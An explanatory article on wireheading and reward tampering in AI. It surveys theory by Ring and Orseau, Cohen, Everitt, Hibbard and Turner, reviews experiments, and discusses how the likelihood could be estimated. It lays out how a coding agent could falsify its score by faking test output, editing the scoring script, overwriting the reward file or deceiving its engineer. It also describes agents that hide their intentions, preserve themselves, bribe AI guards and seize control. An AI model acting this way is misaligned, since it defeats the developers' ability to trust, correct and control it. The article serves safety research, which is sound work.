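# How likely is wireheading in advanced AI systems, and can the likelihood be estimated reliably?

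## What counts as wireheading in an AI system, and what would its probability be a probability of?

An AI agent wireheads when it interferes with the process that measures, computes or delivers its reward. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a game-playing program or a language model that writes and runs code. Reward is the number that a training process assigns to the agent's behaviour and uses to adjust the agent. Developers try to tie high reward to good work, but an agent that wireheads gets high reward without doing the work.

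AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, illustrates wireheading with a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied the agent is with its situation. The agent wireheads when it reaches in and turns the counter up. This could be harmless, because an AI that has set its own reward to the maximum might stop doing anything and become useless to its owners. A powerful AI might instead try to prevent anyone from turning the counter back down. Researchers have argued since at least 2001 about how likely any of this is, partly because they use "wireheading" to mean several different things.

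### How a reward number shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm changes the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses one of the simplest versions, the REINFORCE algorithm. A language model receives a task and writes a response, which earns a reward. The algorithm subtracts a running average of earlier rewards from this reward, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the response more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each training run repeats this process for 500 rounds.

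The model doesn't need to know what reward is for this loop to work, because the number acts on its parameters from outside. Whether the model comes to care about the number after enough rounds is a separate, contested question.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on requests such as "write a function that sorts dates in mixed formats", each with twenty tests. When the agent has finished, a scoring script runs its program against the tests and writes the fraction passed to a file, which the training algorithm reads as the reward. Occasionally an engineer marks a sample of the programs, and the company uses the marks to correct the script. The script and the engineer are both graders, a term for anything or anyone that scores an AI's output.

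### Where an agent could interfere

Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that something physical always has to compute a reinforcement learning agent's reward, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors", even though textbooks describe reward as coming from the environment. They noted that an agent with a broad enough range of action could tamper with this physical component.

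Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In a simplified version of their notation, the world is in state S, the grader receives an observation O = g(S; α), and the reward is R = f(O; β), where α determines how the state appears in the observation and β is the settings of the scoring rule. An agent can raise R by doing its job, which changes S, or by tampering with α or β. In one of their toy worlds, the agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock, but it can also, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, which changes α without moving any real diamonds.

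The coding agent has four such openings:

- The sensor. The script knows the program only through the output of the test run, so the agent could feed it a fake record of twenty passes.
- The scoring program. The agent could edit the script so that it returns full marks for anything.
- The stored value. The agent could leave the script alone and overwrite the file that holds the fraction before the training algorithm reads it.
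- The human. The agent could deceive or pressure the engineer whose marks correct the script.

Amodei and colleagues considered wireheading particularly worrying when a human provides the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This case is also the hardest to distinguish from legitimate behavior, since an agent can also raise the score an engineer gives it by writing a good program. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent has broken the conditions under which the user expected the score to track the task. This test helps, but people will still disagree about whether flattery counts as wireheading.

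Definitions of wireheading vary. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the reward code and has separate terms for influencing the users and manipulating the inputs. Everitt and colleagues call all of these "reward tampering". A broad definition of wireheading, covering all four openings, is more useful for an estimate because a falsified score matters to a developer largely regardless of which file the agent changed.

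### What wireheading is not

Suppose the coding agent reads the twenty tests and writes a program that is a table of the twenty expected answers. The program scores full marks but fails on any other date. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward through an unintended solution while the reward process stays intact. The scoring script works as written, and the fault lies in having only twenty visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing visible tests and achieving the real aim. It gives coding agents one set of tests to work towards and uses a held-out set to represent the real aim, on tasks that run from 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

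The distinction between gaming and wireheading matters in practice because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting point out that gaming requires a better specification of the task, whereas wireheading requires preventing the agent from gaining control of the reward signal. Adding more hidden tests will not stop an agent that can edit the score.

Much of the literature nevertheless groups wireheading and specification gaming together as "reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues used that phrase broadly and treated wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) equates reward hacking with specification gaming, but its examples include earlier work in which an OpenAI model, o3-mini, learned to rewrite grading scripts, which is wireheading in the sense above. Moynihan and Sandberg, in *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?*, make the opposite mistake by applying "wireheading"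 to an AI that was supposed to finish a boat race and instead skidded in an endless circle collecting items along the track. The game awarded points for those items, and the AI never touched the mechanism that counted the points, so this is a clear case of specification gaming.

Some cases are unclear. Everitt and colleagues class tampering with the grader's input as a kind of gaming. Or suppose the company asks for a faster program and the agent replaces the timer with one that always reads zero. A workable test is whether the agent changed how its work is scored or found work that scores highly under the unchanged scoring. By that test, replacing the timer is wireheading, but someone who regards the timer as part of the program under test could reasonably disagree.

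Gaming and wireheading are things an agent does, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing actions, based on what the agent believes the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model partway through training. A user asked for an odd number, but the model could see from attached data that the grader rewarded even ones, and it set the request aside to satisfy the grader, without interfering with the reward process. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, so one model may think about graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in ordinary chat. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker may "in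 the limit" try to seize the reward process directly, but a model can seek reward without ever wireheading.

"Reward optimizer" is a stronger term, for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Given a choice between a working date sorter that a broken script will score at zero and a useless one that will get full marks, the coding agent would pick the useless one if it were a reward optimizer, and it would make the same kind of choice across many kinds of task.

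### Where the word came from

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in the 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. His wireheads are people with an implant that sends current into the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die because they neglect everything else. Niven had in mind 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain.

The word was being applied to AI by 2001, when Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* rejected the story of a mind with a "pleasure counter" that decides its real goal is to raise the counter without limit, "gobbling whole solar systems" to store ever larger numbers. If the indicator of success always displaces success itself, he asked, why would the mind stop at the counter instead of replacing it with its own beliefs about the counter? He also argued that an AI that regards its goal system as a means to its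 goals would see a short circuit in that system as a design flaw. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, was less reassured and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

Yampolskiy could find very few real cases of wireheading in machines. Both of his examples came from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and that could modify its own rules. Eurisko kept track of which rules had contributed to good results. One rule that arose did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so its own rating soared. The rule tampered with a stored record of merit, but Eurisko was not an advanced AI system.

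### Why "the probability of wireheading" is not yet a question

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It is of little use unless people can agree afterwards whether the claim came true. "Advanced AI will wirehead" does not meet that standard because it leaves at least five things unspecified.

The probability depends partly on the kind of system. Tomasik (2014) separates simple learners, which optimize their raw input signals, from agents whose goals concern the outside world as they believe it to be. He tentatively suggests that many agents would avoid wireheading, some because they are too dumb to work out how and others because they are smart enough to see that it would not serve their present goals. If he is right, the probability need not rise steadily with ability.

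The probability of wireheading also depends on opportunity. Africa and Ting list three conditions that favour it: the agent can influence the measurement, that influence stays available, and the manipulated reward stays higher than the honest one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a satiation signal that they could refill themselves. They wireheaded in both tasks tested, and a modest penalty for refilling was enough to get them doing the task again. An estimate may therefore be about agents that can reach their reward process, or about agents in general. The two are linked because the chance that an agent has access and wireheads equals the chance that it has access multiplied by the chance that it wireheads given access. Access also depends on whether the system is in training or deployment. *Towards Understanding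 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting rewards during training from gaming tasks in deployment, and a deployed model may have no live reward to manipulate.

The claim also has to specify which acts count, for the reasons above, how often they must occur, and a date. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one act in n runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 runs and more than 99.99% for 100,000. Over 100,000 runs, the agent is nearly certain to tamper at least once, but the claim that it will tamper in most runs is false.

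With all five in place, people could check the answer to the question. For example, before the end of 2030, will any leading developer's coding agent with write access to its own scoring script falsify its score in more than half of the training runs in which honest work would earn less?

The natural way to estimate a probability is from past frequencies, but these depend on the reference class, the set of past cases counted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) collects measurements of reward hacking that show how much the choice of class matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. On a different benchmark, the newest Claude models reward hacked in 0% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, and tighter test environments cut the rate by 87.7%. These figures are not rates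 of wireheading, because "reward hacking" also includes plain gaming.

Forecasters can also be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which a single forecast about a kind of system that does not yet exist cannot provide.

### Four events that share the name

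People who talk about the chance of wireheading may mean the chance of any of four events. The table lists these events, worded so that each can happen only if the one above it does. The credences are invented, and represent an imaginary person's views about systems up to some fixed date.

| Event | What it would mean for the coding agent | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A single act | In at least one run, it falsifies its score | 99% |
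| A stable preference | It is a reward optimizer: offered the choice, it reliably falsifies the score and leaves the task undone | 40% |
| A preference from ordinary training | The same, though nobody instructed it or set out to train it to want reward | 20% |
| Seizure of power | An agent with that history takes control of computers, money or people to keep its score high | 2% |

These numbers are consistent with one another. The person puts the chance of a single act at 99%, the chance of a stable preference given that acts occur at 40%, the chance that any such preference came from ordinary training at 50%, and the chance that such an agent seizes power at 10%. The product, 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, is about 0.02. This person could therefore honestly give "the probability of wireheading" as 99%, meaning a single act, or as 2%, meaning that all four conditions hold.

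Evidence for one row can also be nearly worthless for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of held-out trials. This is good evidence that single acts happen but only weak evidence about ordinary training because, according to the review, the training tasks formed an artificial curriculum that may not arise naturally.

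The 2% in the bottom row excludes takeovers by an AI whose reasons are unrelated to reward and by an AI that somebody deliberately trained to want reward, so it is not this person's total probability of an AI takeover. Someone who disagrees with the figure can say which of the four factors is wrong. For example, the claim that ordinary training almost never produces reward optimizers concerns a different factor from the claim that a reward optimizer would have every reason to seize control.

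## Does theory show that a capable reward-maximizing agent would take over its reward?

Researchers have tried to work out mathematically whether an agent that maximizes reward would have reason to seize control of its reward. They define an idealized agent and what it values, then derive what it would do. The agent tampers with its reward in some of these arguments but not in others, depending mainly on whether it values a signal or the state of the world that the signal is supposed to track.

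### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave their idealized agents a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The agent can program the box with a function d, so that when the world sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o). For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent is write access to the file that holds its score.

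Ring and Orseau modelled the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected value. Ring and Orseau compared four versions that differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
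| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Yes, to set the number to its maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, when the box can produce those observations faster than work can |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Not consistently, because a sequence it wrote itself teaches it little |

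Ring and Orseau also calculated how confident the reinforcement-learning agent must be that the box exists to be sure to use it. Let p be that credence and r the average reward the agent expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, since the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes that honest work earns a reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is about 67% when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

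Worryingly, the reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a human drug user, needs to falsify only its reward number and keeps an accurate view of everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to distort their own view of the world. Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite their code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, because once the box delivers full reward at every step, only losing its code can reduce its reward.

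Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They also assumed that nothing in the outside world can detect what the agent has programmed into the box, so nothing there reacts to the deception itself.

Africa and Ting have since proved a simpler result from the three conditions described earlier. For example, if manipulating the measurement always earns 1 and an honest action earns at most 0.8, an agent that takes one honest action and then behaves optimally earns at least 0.2 less than an agent that manipulates throughout. The result holds no matter how heavily the agent discounts later reward.

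The proof is sound, but its premises assume most of its conclusion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a similar proposition, which assumes that rewiring the reward guarantees more than twice what any legitimate action could earn. Neither result explains why a real agent would be in such a favourable position, or how it would find out that it was.

### Two explanations of the same reward

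*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that doesn't know where its reward comes from and has to learn this from experience. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The box is never wrong, so the thought experiment sets aside the problem of choosing a bad measure.

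The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, so the agent earns more by making the world better. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit the agent's whole history perfectly, and more experience of the same kind cannot show the agent which is right. Cohen and colleagues say that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

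The agent can test the distal model against the proximal one by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens and checking whether its reward follows the box or the paper. The reward will follow the paper, because the agent's algorithm treats whatever arrives through the wire as reward. This result refutes the distal model and leaves the agent with the proximal one.

The experiment could be worth running even if the agent strongly doubts the proximal model. Suppose the agent gives that model a credence of 1%. Honest work earns 0.5 per step and controlling the camera would earn 1, a gain of 0.5 per step. The agent has 10,000 steps left, and running the experiment means giving up 1 unit of reward. The expected gain is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 units, and the agent would break even at a credence of 1 in 5,000.

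The agent needs only uncertainty and enough time to benefit from the answer, not an existing preference for tampering. If it cared about only the next five steps, the expected gain would be 0.025 and the experiment would not be worth running.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this correction would also have to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward is what the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thought that repeated corrections of this kind might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and that someone should investigate this.

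### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to conclude that an agent that learns about its reward would take over. The right-hand column draws on Cohen's account of how each could fail, from his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does | A narrow agent might do its one task well without asking where reward comes from |
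| 2 | The agent is likely to weigh the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Cohen designed a pessimistic agent that does not, and agents kept close to imitating people may not either |
| 3 | The agent is not likely to have a large bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would find "reward comes from winning" a far simpler idea |
| 4 | A cheap experiment can separate the two models | A short-sighted agent has too little time to profit from the answer, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use it |
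| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Operators could seal the agent in with its human overseer and end the run if anything breaches the seal |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win | AI might never become that much more capable than people |

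The first four assumptions lead the agent to the proximal model, and the last two let it act on that model against human opposition.

Whether the third assumption holds depends heavily on the agent's work. For a chess program, the proximal model has to include the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras has to add little to represent reward as coming from one of them. The coding agent is about as exposed as an agent can be, because it works with files and scripts, and its reward is a number that a script writes to a file.

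Much of the argument for takeover depends on the agent's long horizon. An agent that quietly set its own reward to the maximum would risk being switched off the next day, so Cohen argues that the plan with the highest expected reward also includes removing everyone who could intervene. The agent would keep reducing the risk even once it was fairly safe. If further effort could raise its chance of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, a pure maximizer would make the effort, because its goal doesn't penalize effort.

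Using other AIs as guards might not help. Cohen points out that if the guards satisfy the same assumptions, the strongest agent can offer them guaranteed maximum reward for not raising the alarm, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen also doubts that a weaker agent would tamper with its reward on a smaller scale, since any visible tampering would get it switched off. If he is right, a far-sighted agent that intends to tamper could look the same as one that never will, until it is strong enough to succeed. The absence of past tampering would then be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

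The six assumptions use words like "likely" and "probably", so accepting all of them still doesn't make takeover certain. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) repeats the claim on the condition that the agent's possible actions permit such an outcome and the other assumptions hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the original work as a "limiting-case analysis".

### Tampering as a motive for self-preservation

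*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward-trained AI to a bear cub whose trainer gives it fish for doing tricks. When the bear is grown, it discovers that it can simply take the fish.

In the AI's case, Bengio and colleagues imagine an agent that has earned reward for many different tasks. A simple agent associates reward with doing what people ask. An agent that understands how its own training works may notice that each success ended with a high value in a particular memory location. Writing that value directly would earn reward on every task, and also when nobody has set one. They therefore regard tampering as the correct generalization from the agent's past rewards, even if the agent never had a chance to tamper during training.

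On this account, an agent that expects to tamper with its reward later already has a reason to preserve itself, because it must keep running to collect the reward. People who noticed the tampering would probably shut it down. To collect its reward indefinitely, it would need electricity, spare parts and protection from those people, which might mean controlling much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for that, its best policy would be to behave well and deceive people about its intentions.

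Bengio and colleagues say that tampering is optimal "under mild assumptions", citing Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Cohen is an author of both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier result. Whether the assumptions are mild is also debatable, since Cohen says the second one doesn't have to be true and that he built an agent for which it fails.

The argument also assumes that the agent maximizes reward over all future time. The REINFORCE loop described earlier scores each response separately and gives it no credit for reward in later rounds. An agent that cared only about the current round would have little reason to secure a power supply. The bear comparison is also imperfect, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it.

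### Agents that would refuse

In a 2014 literature survey, Yampolskiy reported that many people expected rational self-improving machines to choose not to wirehead. Others believed that any system able to understand and change itself would give itself counterfeit reward and stop doing useful work. He didn't count how many people held each view, so we can't get a percentage from his survey. He disagreed with the optimists and also doubted that developers could just lock the reward away. He thought that hiding or hard-wiring it would probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligent system could break the protection, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on its designers.

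The optimists' main argument depends on which goals an agent uses to judge a change to itself. Tomasik imagines an agent considering whether to rewrite its own code so that it always reports the maximum value. The rewrite looks perfect if the agent judges it by the goals it will have afterwards, because everything will then score the maximum. But if the agent uses its current goals, it refuses, because it foresees that it would stop working towards them. A coding agent that wanted working software, for example, would see that the rewrite leads to no software.

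*The Veto Variable* reports that Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter reached a similar conclusion formally in 2016. They found that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges possible futures by its present utility function, the rule that assigns values to outcomes, but dangerous when it judges them by the scores its future self will give. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is also at risk, because it is indifferent to changes that could corrupt its goals.

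Hibbard applied the same idea to the delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he accepted that knowledge-seeking agents avoid the box but considered them too specialized to be a general solution. His agents learn a model of the world from their observations, and their utility depends on the state of the world in that model. In the toy world with rocks and diamonds, such an agent could predict that taping pictures to its lens would fill its view with diamonds but leave the goal area empty, and its utility would depend on the goal area.

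Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses himself as an example. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife now and can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing them. He concedes that the approach requires an accurate model of the world, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

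An agent that takes its values from people could also try to change what those people value. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that humans hold at a different time. If their earlier values were the standard, the agent would gain nothing by manipulating people later.

These arguments are compatible with the delusion box argument and with Cohen's. Judging actions by its present goals protects an agent from wireheading only if those goals concern the world. If the coding agent's present goal is to keep the number in the score file high for as long as possible, it can judge tampering by that goal and approve of it. Cohen's agent is different because it starts out unsure what its goal is and treats reward as evidence about that goal.

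Tomasik wrote that he was not sure his conclusion was correct, and that he had heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves. He also stressed that specifying goals about the world remains extremely difficult even if an agent would never tamper with them.

### Which designs remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues made the question more precise with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximize, and circles for everything else that matters, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward.

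If there is no such path, there is no incentive, but a path shows only that there may be one. They therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering could be a means to more reward. They note an exception for an agent whose reward is already at the maximum whatever happens.

In one of their toy worlds, the scoring rule has two switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The rule starts out wrong and rewards rocks. A user will correct it if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip the switches itself. A standard agent sets both switches to positive and collects everything.

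The first remedy is to have the agent score all future events by the current rule. In the notation used earlier, a standard agent adds up f(O; β) using the settings β will have at each future step. The redesigned agent uses the present β throughout, so it gains nothing by making the rule more generous.

This remedy has two versions, which behave very differently:

- One agent foresees that a new rule would change its own later behaviour. It protects the present rule, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
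- The other plans as if the present rule will govern all its later choices, so it has no reason either to change the rule or to protect it. It lets the user correct the rule and collects diamonds, as intended.

The first version of the agent has no incentive to wirehead, but it resists developers' attempts to correct mistakes in its scoring rule.

The second version is safe only under certain conditions. One is that the scoring rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the rule, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

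Neither version stops the agent from tampering with the rule's inputs by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. If the agent also uses the camera to navigate, the pictures block useful information, which weakens the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it.

To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea and have the rule score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw camera image. An agent that knows about the pictures still believes the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing. This works only if the rule interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal whether the task is getting done.

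Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a combination of such designs leaves the agent with no incentive to tamper, however capable it becomes. They do not claim to have solved the problem of choosing a good scoring rule, and they leave aside the possibility that training produces an agent with a different goal from the one its designers built in.

Cohen disagrees in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, arguing that an agent using its present scoring rule would still build other agents to gain power and secure the observations that score highest. He thinks tampering with the rule itself is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world, because such an agent has no need to model its own rule as something it could change. He sees tampering with the inputs as the real problem, and says the proposed solution works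 only in a known environment. Developers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand, which nobody can do.

His objection is partly right. The belief-based design doesn't require a handmade model, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn one and discuss what happens when further training changes it. But somebody still has to write or train a rule that can tell from a learned model's internal state whether the task is really done. In the toy world, the rule only has to recognize a belief about where a few diamonds are, but for an agent working in the economy, it would have to interpret beliefs about almost anything, in whatever form the agent stores them. The design therefore shows that a reward-maximizing agent without the incentive is possible in principle, but not that companies could build a useful one.

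### Optimal behaviour and trained behaviour

These results all describe what the optimal policy would do, or what a perfect planner would have reason to do, but training may produce something else. The satiation experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* are a clear case, because Metoyer, who ran them, could calculate what good play looked like.

The agent's signal gave it reward when its artificial "needs" fell, and it could reset those needs by pressing a button. No agent could collect more than 0.75 from the signal in an episode, however often it pressed. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of the two tasks and found that in every layout, at least one way of solving the task yielded more than 0.75. The best policy he found pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task.

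The trained agents did far worse. In the first task, only 2 of 80 training runs with the button learned to solve it, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. In the second task, 0 of 20 runs with the button succeeded, compared with 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the button learned very little, and their choices stayed close to random.

Someone who relied on the optimal policy would have predicted a little harmless tampering and missed the failure. These were small agents in grid worlds, so the numbers themselves are weak evidence about advanced AI. An agent could also tamper less than the optimal policy would, if it never discovers a form of tampering that would have increased its reward.

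### From a theorem to a probability

A theorem about wireheading gives a conditional probability, the chance that an agent tampers if certain conditions hold. The overall chance is

P(tampers) = P(conditions hold) × P(tampers if they hold) + P(conditions fail) × P(tampers if they fail).

At best, a theorem shows that the second factor is close to 1. It doesn't help estimate the first factor, and it doesn't cover agents that don't meet its conditions. Those agents may tamper for other reasons, as Metoyer's did.

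The first factor can vary widely even among people who find every assumption plausible. Suppose someone gives each of Cohen's six assumptions a 90% chance of holding for a particular system. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If they tend to hold or fail together, it could be as high as 90%, and if no two ever fail together, it is 40%. Cohen has assigned his own credences to the assumptions, and he describes the argument as turning uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about the assumptions.

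Several of the conditions depend on what developers choose to build. A company could train agents that care only about the next few steps, stop them from learning after release, or keep them close to imitating people. No theorem can establish what companies will do, but Cohen expects most developers not to give up continual learning or long-term planning without a good reason, because both are very useful.

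The theorems also assume an agent that maximizes reward or treats it as evidence of what it should do. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than by programming in either property. The resulting agent might care about its score, about working software, or about something nobody intended.

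## Does training with rewards produce an AI that wants reward?

Training with rewards can produce an AI that wants reward, but doesn't guarantee it, because different motives can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. A coding agent might even pass its tests out of a collection of habits, with no single aim. An agent that wants the score has an obvious reason to wirehead, which agents with other motives mostly lack.

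### What a reward does to a network

After each response, the REINFORCE algorithm described earlier changes the model's parameters by

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the task and a for the response. πθ(a | s) is the probability the model assigned to that response, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response more likely. R is the reward, b is the running average of earlier rewards, and η sets the size of the step. Algorithms like this one, including PPO, are called policy-gradient methods.

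Suppose the average score so far is 0.6. If a program scores 0.9, training adjusts the parameters to make similar programs more likely, with a weight of 0.3. A score of 0.4 gives a weight of −0.2, so training makes programs like that one less likely. The reward only scales the change to the network. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it.

### Turner's argument

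Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, concluded in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent does not necessarily aim for reward. He thinks it is more accurate to say that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it than to say, as textbooks often do, that a reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot earns these rewards, its network is mostly processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates to its network. Like Tomasik's agent, Turner's robot would refuse to press the button itself, because pressing it would lead to less trash in the can. Turner also explains how an agent could come to have a goal about the world.

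Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people don't have that as their main aim.

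Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the reward-maximizing policy. Turner thinks they are irrelevant because they assume the learner explores far more than any real agent would. Under that assumption, a person would inevitably cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never tried. He accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent behind the delusion box results, would wirehead, but he knows of no reason to think that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

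He concluded that "Wireheading was never a high-probability problem for RL-trained agents" unless someone can explain how thoughts about reward would become an agent's main motive. He described one way this could happen. If you eat a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and you become a little more motivated by reward. He also expected intelligent agents to develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward.

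Turner's argument is more effective against the claim that trained agents want reward by definition than as a prediction of whether they will want it. The formula shows that an agent can earn high reward without aiming for it, but it is equally consistent with an agent that aims only for reward.

### What Turner changed in 2025

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had thought that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in reinforcement learning, when it would have no concept of reward. This is wrong for language models, because before reinforcement learning begins they learn from an enormous amount of text, including discussions of rewards, graders and AIs that chase them. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed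 pretrained language models.

This is one of three reasons he now gives for considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. The second is that the same text contains a stereotype of smart AIs as always trying to get reward, and a model that classifies itself as a smart AI may behave that way. The third is that he now thinks language models are easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to prioritize reward.

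Ease of steering makes somebody more likely to build a reward optimizer deliberately, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary training produces one by accident. Turner still predicts that it won't, and he has published conditions under which his prediction would be wrong. He also still rejects the idea that reward is by definition the agent's goal, and he regards nearly all the cheating seen in language models so far as specification gaming.

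### Does doing well everywhere require trying to get reward?

Cohen thinks Turner's argument fails for any agent that earns high reward across many kinds of task. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he concedes that a chess program could be superhuman at earning reward while trying only to win at chess. He then imagines an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. At first it can't know what a new game rewards. To do well, it has to try things, watch the reward, form a theory of where the reward comes from and act on that theory. Cohen sees no difference between doing this and deliberately optimizing reward.

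An opponent told Cohen that people manage such games by starting with ideas of what success looks like and adjusting them as they play. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. The two sides also disagreed about why people don't chase dopamine, which Cohen attributes partly to innate drives.

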